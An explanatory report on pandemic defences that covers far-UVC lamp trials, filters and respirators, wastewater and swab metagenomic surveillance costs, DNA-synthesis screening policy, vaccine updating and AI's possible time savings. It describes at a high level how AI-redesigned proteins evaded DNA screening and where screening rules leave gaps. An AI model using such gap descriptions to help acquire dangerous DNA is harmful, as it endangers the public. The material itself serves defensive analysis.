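Buonanno and colleagues tested far-UVC in an occupied room at Columbia University where staff empty used mouse cages. This work releases a mouse norovirus, harmless to humans, into the air. Over four months, the researchers turned four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks. The lamps reduced infectious virus in the air samples by 99.8%. Converting that reduction into equivalent air changes per hour is difficult because air moved unevenly through the room. The estimate is 14,800 if the air mixed perfectly and about 1,500 if it mixed badly, with a margin of error that extends down to 200.

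Both rooms did much better than smaller experiments predict. In a benchtop chamber, researchers measure a germ's sensitivity k, in square centimeters per millijoule. If the average light intensity E is in microwatts per square centimeter, then

eACH = 3.6 × k × E.

A common human coronavirus has a k of about 12. At the Leeds chamber's middle setting, E was about 0.14 at head height, so the formula gives about 6 eACH. Eadie and colleagues measured 35, using a bacterium that is harder to kill than the coronavirus. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that tumbling air may expose germs more thoroughly or that benchtop tests may underestimate how sensitive germs are, but the question is unsettled. A designer who relies on the benchtop figures would install several times as many lamps as one who relies on the room tests.

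### Trials in occupied buildings

Fewer live germs in the air should mean fewer infections, but people also catch diseases in places the lamps don't reach. Early experiments with conventional ultraviolet light were promising. In one cited by Eadie and colleagues, guinea pigs breathed air from a tuberculosis ward, and upper-room lamps cut the share infected from 35% to 9.5%.

A large modern trial was less encouraging. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, installed conventional ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. They randomly assigned matched zones to have the devices on or off for six weeks, then swapped them, and repeated this over 110 weeks. Residents had 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9% lower with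 the devices on, but the result was compatible with effects ranging from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase.

A later analysis of the running totals found a statistically significant 12% fewer infections a week. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Shoubridge and Rogers nevertheless presented the trial as a success in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026). The trial could reliably detect only a halving of infections, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it is evidence against claims of a large benefit from devices in shared areas alone. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a review by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, estimated that germicidal light could reduce airborne spread by 30% to 75%.

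The Australian devices didn't use far-UVC. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes over six months. One home had far-UVC lamps only in its common rooms, one also had them in residents' bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms and 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, though the 31% difference could easily have been chance.

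Adding lamps to bedrooms probably would not make the lamps less effective. Each lamp group had only one home, so any other difference between homes could look like an effect of the lamps. The home with the 88% reduction, for example, also cleaned its common rooms daily. The count also included urinary infections, which clean air is unlikely to prevent. Kristensen and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the lamp's manufacturer, call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial.

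Better trials are under way. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French study of conventional ultraviolet light with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. All the devices look switched on, but hidden filters block the light in some, so neither staff nor residents can tell which are working. The study's second winter ended in April 2026. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of far-UVC planned for Nova Scotia, with placebo lamps. Blueprint Biosecurity wants to run a trial in about 50 buildings, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*.

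### Open questions about safety

Short studies in volunteers and longer ones in mice have found no serious harm from filtered far-UVC lamps that stay within exposure limits. But a teacher might spend 30 years under them, and skin cancer can take decades to appear. Founders Pledge calls far-UVC "likely safe" but wants more research on eyes and on people who may be more sensitive. Columbia is still studying the health hazards with US government funding.

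Far-UVC also creates ozone, which irritates the lungs. The light splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone. The ozone reacts with vapors from cleaning products and furniture to produce fine particles and chemicals such as formaldehyde. Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, studied the problem in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes per hour. According to slides on the FDA's website that cite this experiment, the effect is significant only in certain rooms and when lamps exceed current dose limits.

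Poorly ventilated rooms have the most to gain from far-UVC, but they also have the greatest risk of ozone building up because there is less fresh air to dilute it. Stronger lamps would make the buildup worse, which is a reason to be careful about raising the exposure limits even if skin and eyes can tolerate more.

### Filters, fresh air, vapors and respirators

Filters are the obvious alternative to far-UVC, and Damon Binder argued in the analysis Kaufman was answering that they clean air more cheaply. Binder's original comparison used a $2,500 lamp, and he later added the Aerolamp. Kaufman calculates that far-UVC with the Aerolamp costs $53 per eACH over five years in the room described above, the same as the best filter. But filters are noisy at full speed, and people unplug them. Running a filter at half speed roughly doubles its cost per eACH.

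Light has a bigger advantage in large rooms, where it can travel farther before hitting a wall. In a hall of 240 square meters, Kaufman's figures imply a cost of about $270 per eACH for the lamp, allowing for its aging, and $848 for the filter at half speed. But filters also remove smoke and pollen, and anyone can buy them today. The Aerolamp still lacked a safety certification that some building owners want, though Kaufman wrote that a cheaper, certified version was on the way.

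Opening windows costs nothing in mild weather. In winter, if the outdoor air is 15°C colder than the room, bringing in enough of it to match one ten-watt Aerolamp would take about 3.6 kilowatts of heating, unless the ventilation system recovers heat.

Glycol vapors could be the quickest way to treat many rooms. The chemicals are similar to those in theatrical fog, and a simple machine can disperse them. In a children's hospital in the early 1940s, wards with glycol vapor reportedly had 96% fewer colds than wards without it. The randomized Australian trial of ultraviolet light found a reduction of only 9%, so the hospital's figure is hard to believe without a modern repeat. The US Environmental Protection Agency has tested one product, Grignard Pure, in a chamber and lists an emergency exemption for certain indoor spaces in six states (EPA). People would breathe the vapor all day, so its long-term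 safety matters as much as its effect on germs.

A respirator cleans only the air its wearer breathes. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask cuts exposure to a tenth. In a room with three air changes per hour, that is equivalent to adding 27 more. A respirator also works at close range, unlike a lamp. Elastomeric respirators have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, so one can last through an outbreak, whereas a hospital worker may need a new disposable mask every day.

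Respirator stocks have been far too small. In early March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, the standard disposable respirator, while officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic year. Blueprint Biosecurity concluded in 2024 that manufacturers still could not make enough good respirators for a future pandemic, according to Longterm Wiki. If a reusable respirator with filters costs $30, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Employers could store the respirators at work so workers wouldn't have to wait for a delivery.

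The table compares these options in the 30-square-meter room. The costs are rough estimates. The glycol figure is scaled down from Longterm Wiki's estimate of 10 to 50 cents a day per 1,000 square feet.

| Defense | Fewer live germs inhaled | Cost | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Aerolamp | 77% (median microbe) | $520 over five years | Specialized lamps |
| Filters with the same effect | 77% | $520 at full speed, $1,040 at half speed | Widely available |
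| Glycol vapor | Unknown in occupied rooms | $60–$300 over five years, plus equipment | Common chemicals, limited approval |
| Reusable respirator | 90% while worn | About $30 per person | Small stocks, too few factories |

### How long a national program would take

American commercial buildings, which include schools and hospitals, have about nine billion square meters of floor space. At one lamp per 30 square meters, covering all of it would take 300 million lamps and $150 billion, not counting installation. Covering the most crowded tenth would take 30 million lamps and $15 billion.

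Production would limit the pace more than money would. The $2,500 lamp and the $500 Aerolamp both use the same make of light source, Care222. If manufacturers made 100,000 lamps in the first year and doubled their output every year, and each lamp lasted five years, it would take more than eight years to cover a tenth of the floor space and almost 12 to cover all of it. Factories would have to make six million lamps a year just to maintain the first tenth. A government could speed this up by guaranteeing orders, but it would probably want the results of the trials first.

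Filters could reach most classrooms within a year or two, and respirators could reach essential workers sooner if governments ordered them before an outbreak. In an emergency, every country would want them at once, as happened with masks in 2020. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI will help attackers faster than defenders, partly because physical infrastructure can't improve at the speed of computing. The lamp figures support this concern for far-UVC, but stockpiled respirators don't have to improve every year to stay useful.

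It isn't clear who would pay. An office owner who installs lamps gets fewer sick days, but much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building, which is an argument for public money. Covering the most crowded tenth would cost about $3 billion a year, or $9 per American, and unlike a vaccine stockpile it might also prevent colds and influenza in ordinary years. The cost is much higher relative to income in poorer countries. One reader told Kaufman that an Aerolamp would cost about nine months' pay at Nigeria's minimum wage, and Kaufman replied that filters would suit the country better because they also remove dust.

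Research has a similar problem. Works in Progress points out that a company that paid for an expensive trial would also help its competitors, and that the lamps can be sold without a regulator's approval. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to produce the evidence that hospitals and schools want. Philanthropists and government research grants have paid for much of the work so far. Blueprint Biosecurity's plan, published in March 2025, would first establish the right doses and check for biological and chemical effects, then test whether the lamps prevent infections.

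### What clean air does not cover

Clean air would have done little in Congo, where Ebola spread mainly through contact with the sick and the dead. It doesn't stop mosquitoes from spreading chikungunya or contaminated food from spreading cholera. Far-UVC light can kill germs on surfaces, and researchers are testing it on hospital sinks in Bolivia, according to PreMiEr, an American research center. But it can't reach anything in shadow, so people would still need to wash their hands.

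For airborne diseases, the largest gap in protection is the home. Even the model in MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report*, made for Blueprint Biosecurity, includes lamps only outside households. Suppose half of all infections happen in buildings with lamps and a third happen at home. If the lamps prevent 77% of the infections in those buildings, they prevent about 38% of the total. That would be enough to shrink an outbreak in which each person infects 1.5 others. If each person infects three others, the lamps would lower that number to about 1.8, so the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

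These figures are optimistic, since the Australian trial found a much smaller effect in care homes. Families could reduce the remaining risk by running a filter in the sick person's room and wearing respirators when they go in, but they would have to know that the person was infectious. If people spread the disease before they feel ill, much of the exposure at home would happen before the family knew to take these precautions.

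## Can sequencing find a new pathogen early enough to matter?

Families and schools can't take extra precautions against a dangerous disease until they know it is spreading. In Congo in 2026, people learned of an Ebola outbreak late, partly because local laboratories mostly had tests for a different species of the virus. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample, including that of germs nobody thought to look for.

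Most disease surveillance relies on PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero et al., 2026) rates PCR-based methods the fastest and most sensitive, but they find only germs whose sequences the test's designers already knew, and they can miss a known germ that has changed. An outbreak of an mpox strain called clade Ib began in September 2023, but scientists took four months to identify the strain, according to SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, and nobody published a validated PCR test for it until August 2024. Metagenomic sequencing could have shortened these delays, but only if someone in eastern Congo had been collecting and sequencing samples.

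### From a sample to an alarm

Most metagenomic surveillance starts with sewage, because one bottle can contain traces of infections from a million people. One of the largest efforts is CASPER, a network of American laboratories that SecureBio helped set up. SecureBio's detection team called itself the Nucleic Acid Observatory until March 2026.

Staff at a treatment plant collect the sewage, often a little at a time over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the viruses and extracts the genetic material. Much of this material still comes from bacteria and human cells, and some laboratories pay to remove part of that before sequencing. A machine then sequences the material in short fragments, called reads. CASPER typically collects about a billion pairs of reads per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*.

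Software compares the reads with databases of known genomes and raises an alert if any match a listed pathogen of concern. To find engineered viruses, it looks for single reads that join genetic material from two sources. A second program then pieces together the surrounding sequence from other reads, so an analyst can see what the read belongs to. The team once found an engineered cytomegalovirus this way and traced it to harmless vaccine research near one of its sites.

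A new natural virus might not match any listed pathogen or show signs of engineering. Analysts can look for reads that distantly resemble a known virus, or for a sequence that becomes more common week after week. Growth is good evidence of an outbreak, but it takes several samples to detect, and rainwater in the sewers can make the counts fluctuate.

Someone then has to check the reads that the software flags. SecureBio (2026) now gives them to AI models first, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%. Many flagged reads have harmless explanations. In November 2025 the team found mumps downstream from an international airport, and it matched neither the strains in circulation nor the American vaccine. It exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler.

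### How many people are infected before the alarm?

Suppose a laboratory sequences N reads from a city's sewage each week. The number of reads it can expect from a particular virus is N multiplied by the virus's share of all reads, which rises with the number of infections. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, write RA(1%) for the virus's share in a week when 1% of the population catches it. If c percent catch it that week, the expected number of reads is

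R = N × RA(1%) × c.

Each week's reads are proportional to that week's new infections, so the same formula gives the total since the outbreak began if c is the percentage of people who have caught the virus so far. If the laboratory needs K reads before it raises an alarm, the alarm comes when

c = K / (N × RA(1%)).

Grimm and colleagues estimated RA(1%) from three American studies that sampled sewage between 2020 and 2022. The most favorable estimate for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one read in four million. A laboratory that sequenced a billion reads a week would expect 240 reads from the virus by the time 1% of people had caught it. If the laboratory needed 100 reads to raise the alarm, it would do so when about 0.4% of people had caught the virus, or 4,000 people in a city of a million.

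The table shows the formula's results for all three studies, with the alarm set at 100 reads. The costs are Grimm and colleagues' estimates for one site for a year.

| Virus that sheds like | Place | Share infected at the alarm, with a billion reads a week | Yearly cost to detect it at 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect it at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2 | Northern California | 0.4% | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
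| SARS-CoV-2 | Southern California | 1.7% | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| SARS-CoV-2 | Ohio | No alarm | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| Norovirus | Southern California | 0.0009% | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus | Northern California | 0.008% | $86,800 | $144,000 |
| Norovirus | Ohio | 1.2% | $141,000 | $5.91 million |

Norovirus infects the gut, so it is usually much easier to find in sewage. The differences between places are harder to explain. Grimm and colleagues had already adjusted for infection rates, and they suspect that the sewers and the laboratory methods account for much of the remaining differences. A city probably has to try sequencing in its own sewers to learn how well it works there. The threshold of 100 reads is also an assumption. If ten were enough, the laboratory would need only a tenth of the sequencing.

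In Northern California, detecting a virus at 0.01% instead of 1% requires 100 times as many reads but costs only about 14 times as much, because large sequencing machines are cheaper per read. Infections must double 6.6 times to grow a hundredfold, so if they double every five days, spending the extra $1.8 million a year would detect the virus 33 days earlier. That seems a good price for one large city, but a country would have to pay it at many sites.

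Laboratories can cut the cost with hybridization capture, which uses probes to pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. For SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01%, this lowered the estimated cost from $1.98 million to $69,100 in Northern California and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in Southern California. But the probes in those studies targeted about 40 respiratory viruses, and Grimm and colleagues warn that such probes may make an unexpected virus harder to find.

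CASPER has done much better than the table suggests at least once. It found measles in the sewage of more than a million people when only one of them was known to be infected. If people with measles shed as much virus as people with SARS-CoV-2 did in Northern California, one new infection in a million people would yield about 0.02 measles reads per billion reads sequenced. Either people with measles shed far more than that or the team was lucky. One read can be enough to recognize a known virus, but recognizing a new one would take more evidence. SecureBio had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, but says it doesn't know how many cases it missed.

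### Viruses that leave little trace in sewage

Influenza is harder to find than SARS-CoV-2. In April 2025, *Scaling the NAO’s Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimated that detecting a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people had caught it would typically take 75 billion read pairs a week, or three weekly runs on one of the largest sequencing machines. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* gives a price of about $3 per billion letters of genetic code. At 300 letters per pair, sequencing alone would cost about $3.5 million a year.

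Researchers in Louisville, Kentucky, had similar trouble with other respiratory viruses. *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance for respiratory viruses* reports that gut bacteria dominated their sewage data and that respiratory syncytial virus was underrepresented even though clinics were seeing many cases.

Nasal swabs can get around this. SecureBio's field workers collect swabs from volunteers around Boston, and the laboratory pools and sequences them. By March 2026 they had collected more than 16,000, three-quarters of them in the latest respiratory season. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* concludes that, for the same money, swabs could find respiratory viruses earlier than untargeted sequencing of sewage. If a share q of the population has detectable virus in the nose, the chance that m swabs include at least one infected person is

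1 − (1 − q)^m.

If field workers collect 500 swabs a week, the chance that at least one comes from an infected person is 39% in a week when one person in 1,000 is infected and 92% when one in 200 is. These figures are optimistic because field workers may miss people who feel ill and stay home.

Swabs would be less useful against the threat that worries the observatory most, a virus that spreads faster than HIV but is just as hard to notice in its early stages. SecureBio is also studying donated blood, which might help with such a virus. Surveillance can add the most for diseases like this because doctors would notice them last. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modeled three ways to decide when to sequence samples from a deployed military force: waiting for symptoms, watching for changes in wearable sensors, and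 sampling the environment continuously. In the model, environmental sampling detected a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2 soonest, but its advantage shrank when the disease spread very fast or made most infected people ill.

### Current programs and their costs

The CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency funds. According to Adalja and colleagues, this paid for about 1,500 sampling sites covering roughly 45% of Americans. Most of these sites use PCR, and *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* noted in 2025 that no government program used metagenomic sequencing at scale.

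CASPER is much smaller. By the end of 2025 it had sequenced sewage from 27 sites serving about 13 million people, and much of its money comes from philanthropists. Lungfish (2026), a partner program, samples 30 sites in 11 states every week and passes the results to health departments. CASPER's fastest warning so far took seven days from collecting a sample to calling local health officials. SecureBio thinks it can reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment. If infections double every four days, shortening the wait from seven days to three halves the number of infections when the alarm is raised, which is as good as doubling the sequencing.

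The CDC also tests wastewater from aircraft and nasal swabs from international travelers who volunteer. *Strategies for effective pathogen agnostic biosurveillance* describes a program at eight airports around 2024 that had found some Omicron variants of SARS-CoV-2 weeks early. Aircraft wastewater may suit metagenomic sequencing especially well, because SecureBio found in a preliminary comparison that human viruses made up a much larger share of it than of city sewage.

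In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes sequencing these samples at scale, spending $44 million on swabs at 20 airports, $10 million on wastewater from aircraft at six, and $26 million on samples from patients who had tested negative for known respiratory germs. He estimates that the swabs would reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it, and the aircraft wastewater before 0.04% had. Swab results would take less than a day and wastewater results less than two. These estimates come from simulations by someone who worked at the observatory, and CASPER's seven-day record suggests that the two-day target for wastewater is ambitious.

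Sequencing city sewage could also be fairly cheap. Adalja and colleagues report that a program in Houston pays as little as $500 per metagenomic sample. Testing 1,000 sewer districts twice a week at that price would cost $52 million a year. But at the observatory's price, $500 buys at most about half a billion read pairs. Without capture probes, two samples of that size a week would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 when between 0.4% and 1.7% of people had caught it, according to the Californian estimates.

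The president's budget would cut the CDC's funding for genomic surveillance from about $155 million in fiscal year 2026 to $70 million in 2027, less than Grimm's plan alone would cost. The administration has also requested money for Biothreat Radar, a metagenomic program that would return results within 24 hours. Adalja and colleagues warn that uncertain funding makes it hard to keep trained staff, which matters because a new team can't interpret an odd result as well as one that has monitored the same sewers for years.

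Britain has put more emphasis on hospitals. A service that began at Guy's and St Thomas' in London sequences samples from patients with severe lung infections and can identify the cause within about six hours. In late 2024 the government announced plans to extend it to up to 30 hospital sites. The UK Health Security Agency's mSCAPE program analyzes data from such samples for signs of new threats. Doctors can use the results the same day, but this approach can't find a virus before it has made someone seriously ill. The agency also has a project to detect pathogens in wastewater, which the Integrated Security Fund pays for, according to Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*.

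Poorer countries mostly have research studies rather than permanent programs. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics* covers 62 cities on six continents, but its samples date from 2017 to 2019. *Pathogen surveillance in the informal settlement, Kibera, Kenya, using a metagenomics approach* showed, as a proof of concept, that the method can work in a crowded district of Nairobi. Many people also live in places without sewers.

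Airport testing only partly fills the gap. Suppose a new virus is spreading in one country that supplies 1% of the travelers arriving in the United States. By the time 0.015% of all arriving travelers have caught it, 1.5% of the travelers from that country have. If the rest of that country's population is infected at the same rate, 750,000 people in a country of 50 million have caught the virus. An alarm at that point could still give Americans useful warning, but it would come too late to contain the outbreak where it started.

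### What officials can do with an alarm

Suppose infections in a city double every five days, and doctors notice the new disease once 1% of residents have caught it. A sequencing program that collects the decisive sample when only 0.1% have caught it has a lead of 3.3 doublings, or about 17 days. Seven days in the laboratory and five days of discussion among officials would leave fewer than five days. With a three-day laboratory turnaround and a decision the next day, nearly 13 days would remain, and the response would start with about a sixth as many infections as it would if officials had waited for doctors to notice the disease.

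Officials have good reason to hesitate, because most alarms will be false. A network that tests 1,000 sewer districts twice a week handles 104,000 samples a year. If one sample in 10,000 produces a convincing false alarm, officials will face about ten false alarms a year, while a new pandemic virus may appear only once a decade or less often. Testing a second sample in another laboratory would reveal most contamination, but it would take up some of the days gained by early detection.

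In 2025 a contractor found fragments of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein alongside apparently synthetic sequences in American wastewater, and reported to health officials that it could not rule out something malicious. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes the report as full of jargon and unlabeled diagrams. The report arrived just before a holiday weekend, and experts needed several days to establish that the material was a laboratory contaminant.

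A test can correctly detect a pathogen and still mislead people about its source. In 2024, several American sites detected H5 bird influenza in their wastewater and began costly investigations. The virus had come from milk processing and from washing farm vehicles, not from infected people.

The white paper recommends that health departments agree in advance on levels of concern, the actions that go with each level, and who has the authority to order them. No standard system exists, and some airport results do not routinely reach the nearest city. The paper cites PulseNet, an American network that sequences bacteria from food poisoning cases, as the example to follow. Health departments introduced sequencing there together with shared methods and trained staff, and the paper credits PulseNet with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses. However, PulseNet's staff face easier decisions than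 they would with an unknown virus, because they deal with familiar bacteria and can recall a contaminated food.

In 2013, routine testing in Israel found poliovirus in the sewage of the town of Rahat. The health ministry gave children an oral vaccine that it already knew how to use, and no child developed paralysis. Officials facing a new virus would have no vaccine ready, but they could use the first days to hand out respirators, run air filters at full speed and ask people with symptoms to stay home. Laboratories could use the sequence to begin work on a PCR test and a vaccine if they had recovered enough of the genome. A PCR test would let doctors identify which people are infected, which sewage testing cannot do.

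## Which parts of biological defense can be updated quickly?

Laboratories can update PCR tests almost as fast as programmers update software. On January 13, 2020, two days after the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus became public, WHO published a test protocol from a Berlin laboratory. The laboratory had to change only the short pieces of DNA that detect the virus, while the machines and most of the chemicals stayed the same. Updates like this can also go wrong. The CDC sent American laboratories a faulty test in early February, and most of them could not use it until the end of the month.

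Several other defenses also depend on stored information about a germ, including the software that checks DNA orders, vaccines that carry a genetic sequence and, to a lesser extent, antibodies. Adapting them to a new germ may require new information rather than a new invention, so they are the best evidence against calling biology "unpatchable".

### Repairing the software that screens DNA orders

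Biologists often order custom-made DNA from companies. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

In October 2023, Microsoft researchers Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann found that screening software could not reliably recognize some harmful proteins after AI tools redesigned them. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* calls this the first biological "zero day", but says the analogy is imperfect because the researchers were looking for a weakness before anyone exploited it. Horvitz and Wittmann privately told two DNA companies, then worked with a small group that included makers of screening software. They also took advice from Microsoft's security staff and borrowed procedures from computer emergency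 response teams, which coordinate responses to software flaws.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) developed and deployed patches for screening tools before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which reported much better detection. The patched tools still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work, according to computer predictions. The researchers did not make the proteins.

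The project took two years from discovery to publication, according to a Microsoft Research podcast. Software researchers usually wait 90 days to publish, but this group also had to build its tests and decide who could safely see the details. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn that many screening methods may need further patches as AI agents improve, and accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

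This case shows that developers can patch one layer of biological defense, DNA screening, much as they patch a browser, because that layer is itself software. However, screening works only before an attack. Improving it makes dangerous DNA harder to buy but doesn't help people who are already infected.

### Who has to screen

A patch to screening software is useless at a DNA company that doesn't screen its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a DNA manufacturer, writes that companies have largely had to trust one another to screen, and that a company that skips screening may win the order. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, describes an earlier policy that tied federal research money to buying from companies that screen, but let suppliers vouch for their own screening.

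On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the existing U.S. DNA screening policy with a stricter one, 15 months after the deadline the president had set. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified screening software, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

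NIST will test suppliers and their software instead of relying on their claims. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Synthesizers already in laboratories are another gap, much as old routers and cameras are in software security. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports a concern from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the rules encourage manufacturers to buy back or exchange old synthesizers but don't require it.

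American rules also have limited force abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Congress could close the domestic gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of companies that make DNA in signing an open letter calling for such a law, announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

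Even with this support, the rules will take much longer than a software patch. The White House policy takes full effect only in October 2027. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in its next term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the gap would stay open until about 2028. NIST may also lack the money to do its part on time, since its duties under the policy are subject to available funding.

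### Vaccines that accept a new sequence

The updated COVID-19 vaccines of 2022 show how quickly a human vaccine can be changed. On June 30, the FDA advised manufacturers to add the spike protein of the Omicron variants then spreading. It authorized the new vaccines 62 days later, on August 31. The agency relied on animal tests, human trials of a similar Omicron vaccine, and long experience with the original vaccine, without waiting for an efficacy trial or human results from the exact formula.

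Only about 17% of Americans had received the updated vaccine by May 2023, eight months after it became available. The next version, released in autumn 2023, prevented roughly half of symptomatic infections among recipients in its first few months. Scientists had updated the vaccine quickly, but most people either did not want the new dose or did not get around to it, much like the lag in installing software patches.

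Manufacturers have regularly updated influenza vaccines for decades. Each February, WHO recommends strains for the next northern winter, and manufacturers deliver the vaccine about six months later. Regulators do not ask for a new efficacy trial for each update. But the virus keeps changing during production. In the 2014–15 season, after the main strain had drifted away from the one in the vaccine, vaccination prevented only about 19% of influenza cases that needed medical care in the United States.

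Faster manufacturing would let WHO choose the strains later. Moderna reported in 2025 that its mRNA influenza vaccine was about 27% more effective than a standard vaccine in a large trial of people aged 50 and over. The trial did not test manufacturing speed, but it reduced doubt about whether vaccines made on the faster mRNA platform can protect against influenza as well as standard ones.

Regulators can skip the efficacy trial for an updated vaccine because an earlier version has already protected people and they know roughly what immune response to look for. They have neither kind of evidence for a virus from an unfamiliar family, so the first vaccine against it needs human trials even if developers can design it on an existing platform in an afternoon.

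### One vaccine for a family of viruses

A vaccine that works against many related viruses would not need an update for each one. For example, in 2019 the FDA approved the vaccine Jynneos against both smallpox and mpox, whose viruses belong to the same genus. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, health departments began vaccinating patients' contacts from existing stocks within weeks. American studies later estimated that two doses prevented 66% to 86% of cases.

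But the virus was not new, and scientists had long known that smallpox vaccination protected against it. The United States also had too few finished doses that summer. Ebola is less encouraging. In 2026, Congo had a licensed vaccine against one species of the virus, but nobody knew whether it would work against another.

Vaccines against whole families of influenza viruses or coronaviruses are further behind. Many target parts of the virus that change slowly, such as the stem of the main influenza surface protein. In one small trial, volunteers still had antibodies against the stem at least 18 months after vaccination. Such trials show that people can produce broad antibodies, but neither they nor any large trial has shown that these antibodies would prevent disease from a virus nobody has yet seen.

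### Antibodies prepared in advance

Researchers can also collect promising antibodies before an outbreak. The COVID-19 treatment sotrovimab came from an antibody found in someone who had recovered from SARS in 2003. It bound to a part of the spike protein that the two viruses shared. In its main trial, it cut hospital admissions and deaths among high-risk patients by 79%.

The FDA did not authorize sotrovimab, an antibody drug for COVID-19, until May 26, 2021, 501 days after the virus's sequence became public. Its developers started with a useful antibody but still had to adapt it, manufacture it and test it in patients. Less than a year later, the FDA withdrew the authorization because a new variant had made the drug much less effective.

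A quicker method would be to inject mRNA from which the patient's own cells make the antibody. In a small trial published in 2021, volunteers who received such mRNA made an antibody against chikungunya at levels the researchers expected to be protective. The trial did not test whether the antibody prevented the disease.

The evidence is stronger for CD388, a drug that joins an influenza antiviral to a fragment of an antibody. The fragment keeps the drug in the body for months, and the drug targets a site that influenza strains have in common. In a trial of about 5,000 adults, one injection of the highest dose prevented 76% of symptomatic influenza over 24 weeks. If larger trials confirm this, a government could store the drug and begin using it in the first days of an influenza pandemic, though it would not work against a coronavirus.

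### How much time AI can save

Computer engineers have a rule for the benefit of speeding up one part of a process, which they call Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. Suppose a process takes T days and one step takes a share f of that time. If AI makes the step s times faster, the process takes

T × (1 − f + f/s) days.

The saving cannot exceed f, however large s becomes. Design took two of the 342 days that Moderna needed to reach authorization, so even instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. The next table shows how much time Moderna would have saved if AI had halved the length of each step.

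| Step | Days taken | Share of total | Days saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.6% | 1 |
| Preparation for the first injection | 63 | 18% | 32 |
| Early human trials | 133 | 39% | 67 |
| Large trial and review | 144 | 42% | 72 |

The law applies to days rather than infections. If infections double every ten days, 13% fewer people will have been infected when a vaccine arrives two days earlier, so even a small saving is worthwhile. Saving 67 days would matter far more, but that time would have to be cut from the trials.

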